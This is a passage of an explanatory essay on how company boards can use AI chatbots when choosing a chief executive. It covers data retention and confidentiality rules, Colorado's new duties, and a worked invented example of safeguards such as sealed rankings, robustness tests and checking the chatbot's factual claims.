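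European law forbids companies to hold personal data longer than they need it, so a board should not keep everything forever. Colorado requires companies to keep records for at least three years. A board should choose one retention period before the search starts, apply it to every candidate's records, and extend it only if a dispute looks likely.

### Candidates' files in a public chatbot

A finalist may be running another listed company whose directors do not know she might leave. If her name leaks, she could lose her job and her company's share price could fall. A director on the hiring board who uploads her file to a personal chatbot account may be giving it to a supplier that can train on it or disclose it.

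According to Potomac Law, a federal court in Colorado ruled in *Morgan v. V2X* that confidential lawsuit documents could be put into an AI tool only under a contract that stops the supplier from training on them or passing them to others, and that guarantees deletion on request. The court accepted that this would rule out most free and cheap tools. The order does not bind boards, but its conditions would make a good minimum for protecting candidates' files.

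Using a company chatbot account only partly protects the board's confidentiality. The company's IT staff may be able to read the account's logs, and they ultimately report to the chief executive the board may be planning to replace. An account run by an outside law firm would be safer, though more expensive. Some material should stay out of any chatbot, such as a reference from someone who spoke on condition that only the committee would hear it.

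The duties discussed so far have quite different standing:

| What the board should do | Status |
|---|---|
| Keep the final decision with the directors | Existing company law; the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions |
| Tell candidates beforehand that software will influence the choice | Law in Colorado from January 2027; in the EU from December 2027, if the AI Act covers chief executives |
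| Explain the software's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days | Law in Colorado from January 2027; the duty to give specific reasons is in proposed rules |
| Preserve relevant chats when a lawsuit is likely | Existing law in the United States |
| Save prompts routinely and be able to trace how they affected the decision | Professional guidance, beyond the minimum records that state laws require |
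| Use only accounts that meet the three conditions in *Morgan* | Proposal, adapted from a court order about lawsuits |

### A search from criteria to vote

No law sets out a full procedure for using AI in a chief executive search, so this example is a proposal. Tolland Pumps, an invented manufacturer with nine directors, needs a new chief executive. In March the board agrees on four criteria and their weights, and on how much profit it would give up to keep its oldest factory open. A chatbot's comments on the draft show that one requirement, 20 years in the pump industry, merely describes the incumbent. The directors remove it, and the company secretary files the dated list.

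The search firm's software cuts 180 names to 12. Tolland's contract requires the firm to disclose this, and the nominating committee reads a random 20 of the 168 rejected files. If the software had wrongly rejected eight people, a sample of 20 would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 40 an 89% chance. In one file, the committee finds that the software counted a woman's two years of caring for a parent as unemployment. It has the firm correct the fault and run the screening again.

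By June there are three finalists: Adeyemi, who runs Tolland's service division, and two outsiders, Brandt and Castellano. Each director scores them against the criteria and gives the secretary a sealed ranking. Five directors rank Brandt first, three Adeyemi and one Castellano.

The board's law firm waits until then to run the chatbot, and first puts all the files into the same style. It varies the names and the order between runs, and the chatbot usually ranks Adeyemi first. But when the firm deletes two sentences in which Brandt insists that people should check AI's work, the chatbot ranks Brandt first. Attitudes to AI are not among the criteria, and the directors had agreed to disregard any ranking that a change unrelated to the criteria could reverse. The law firm therefore keeps the ranking from them until after the vote.

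The directors receive the chatbot's 14 factual claims about the finalists. One director, Ruth Amsel, has to trace each claim to a document, and she confirms 11. Two are false, including a claim that Brandt closed a factory she had promised to keep. The factory had closed before she arrived. Amsel cannot find a source for the remaining claim and strikes it out. One of the true claims, which every director had missed, is that half the growth in Adeyemi's division came from a single contract that ends next year.

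The committee asks Adeyemi about the contract and gives him a week to reply. He shows that the customer has agreed to renew part of it. Brandt answers a former colleague's complaint, which the committee has worded to keep the colleague anonymous. The directors then rank the finalists again. One of Adeyemi's supporters and Castellano's only supporter switch to Brandt, and the board elects her seven to two.

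A director writes two pages of reasons for the decision without using the chatbot. The director cites Brandt's record, the interviews and the remaining risk in Adeyemi's contract, and the reasons would make sense to a reader who did not know the board had used software. A separate paragraph records what the software did.

### How the safeguards can fail

| Safeguard | Cost | Failure it catches | How it becomes a formality |
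|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria first | A long meeting and less freedom later | Criteria bent to suit a favourite | The board uses words such as "vision" that fit anyone |
| Sample of rejected files | A day or two of reading | Good candidates whom the software dropped | The search firm picks the sample |
| Sealed rankings | About an hour per director | Directors copying the software or the chair | Directors ask a chatbot at home first |
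| Varied names and order | Legal or staff time | Rankings that depend on irrelevant details | The board explains away a failed test |
| Named fact-checker | Several days of a director's time | False or untraceable claims | The checker asks the same chatbot to confirm them |
| Candidates' answers | A week's delay and some risk of leaks | Mistakes that only the candidate can correct | The board has already made up its mind |
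| Independent reasons | A day of drafting | A choice that no director can defend | A chatbot writes them after the vote |

All these safeguards depend on people doing real work, which the law can require but not easily verify. Colorado's act requires a reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. A regulator can check authority and training from documents, but deference is harder to detect. At a bank that reviews thousands of loans, an auditor can count how often staff overrule the software, but a board chooses chief executives too rarely for that. If the board chooses the candidate the software recommended, the directors may have deferred to the software or reached the same conclusion themselves.

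The law firm could test the fact-checker by adding two false claims to the chatbot's list and removing them before the other directors see it. If the list then has 14 claims and she checks only seven, chosen at random, she would find both planted claims just 23% of the time, so the test would usually reveal that she hadn't checked them all. The test would cost almost nothing, but directors may resent it.

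A diligent checker can find a false statement in the chatbot's list, but she may not notice a fact that it left out, because the list directs her attention to what it contains. At least one director should therefore read the finalists' files in full before seeing the list. Together, the safeguards could add several weeks to a search. If a chief executive dies or resigns suddenly, a board that has no time for them should leave the software's ranking out of the decision.

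### What shareholders and candidates would learn

American listed companies must announce a new chief executive within four business days and give the person's background and main terms of pay. They do not have to explain how the board chose. The rules are stricter for new directors. If a company pays a firm to find or evaluate nominees, it must tell shareholders what that firm does. Extending that rule to chief executives, and to the software such firms use, would be a modest reform. Britain's governance code already asks companies to describe in their annual reports how they make board appointments, or to explain why they have not.

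A useful statement could be short. Tolland might say that an AI system screened the long list and supplied facts about the finalists, name the company that made the system, and say that the board tested it and disregarded its ranking. Shareholders would learn nothing from a statement that Tolland "uses advanced tools to support its decisions". A claim that people alone had chosen from the whole field would mislead them.

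Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask to inspect a Delaware company's records. Since the law changed in 2025, they can usually see only formal documents, such as minutes and papers that went to the board. These would probably include Amsel's list but not a director's private chat. But if a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the closest equivalent, which might include chats.

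The board should tell candidates at the start how it will use AI, so that they can correct their files and ask for another arrangement. Afterwards, a losing finalist should be able to hear the main reasons for the decision from a director. A board that withholds the reasons for fear of helping her sue may prompt her to sue to get them.

### Who reviews the board

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues. Candidates can still sue for discrimination, and under the act using software is no defence. Courts seldom second-guess an informed board's choice of chief executive. Shareholders can vote against directors but rarely know enough about a search to judge it.

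Somebody should therefore review the search later, perhaps one year and three years after the appointment. The reviewer would open the sealed rankings, the software's ranking and the written reasons, and compare them with what happened. Directors who joined the board after the appointment would be better placed to choose the reviewer, because those who took part have an interest in a favourable report and a consultant they hire has a reason to please them.

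Tolland would learn little from one such file, since a good result may be luck, but boards could learn a great deal from hundreds of them. If American listed companies deposited their rankings with a university, researchers could within a few years compare directors' forecasts with those of AI systems, at least for the people appointed. Companies would probably refuse to take part if shareholders' lawyers could obtain the files, so legislators might first have to protect the files.
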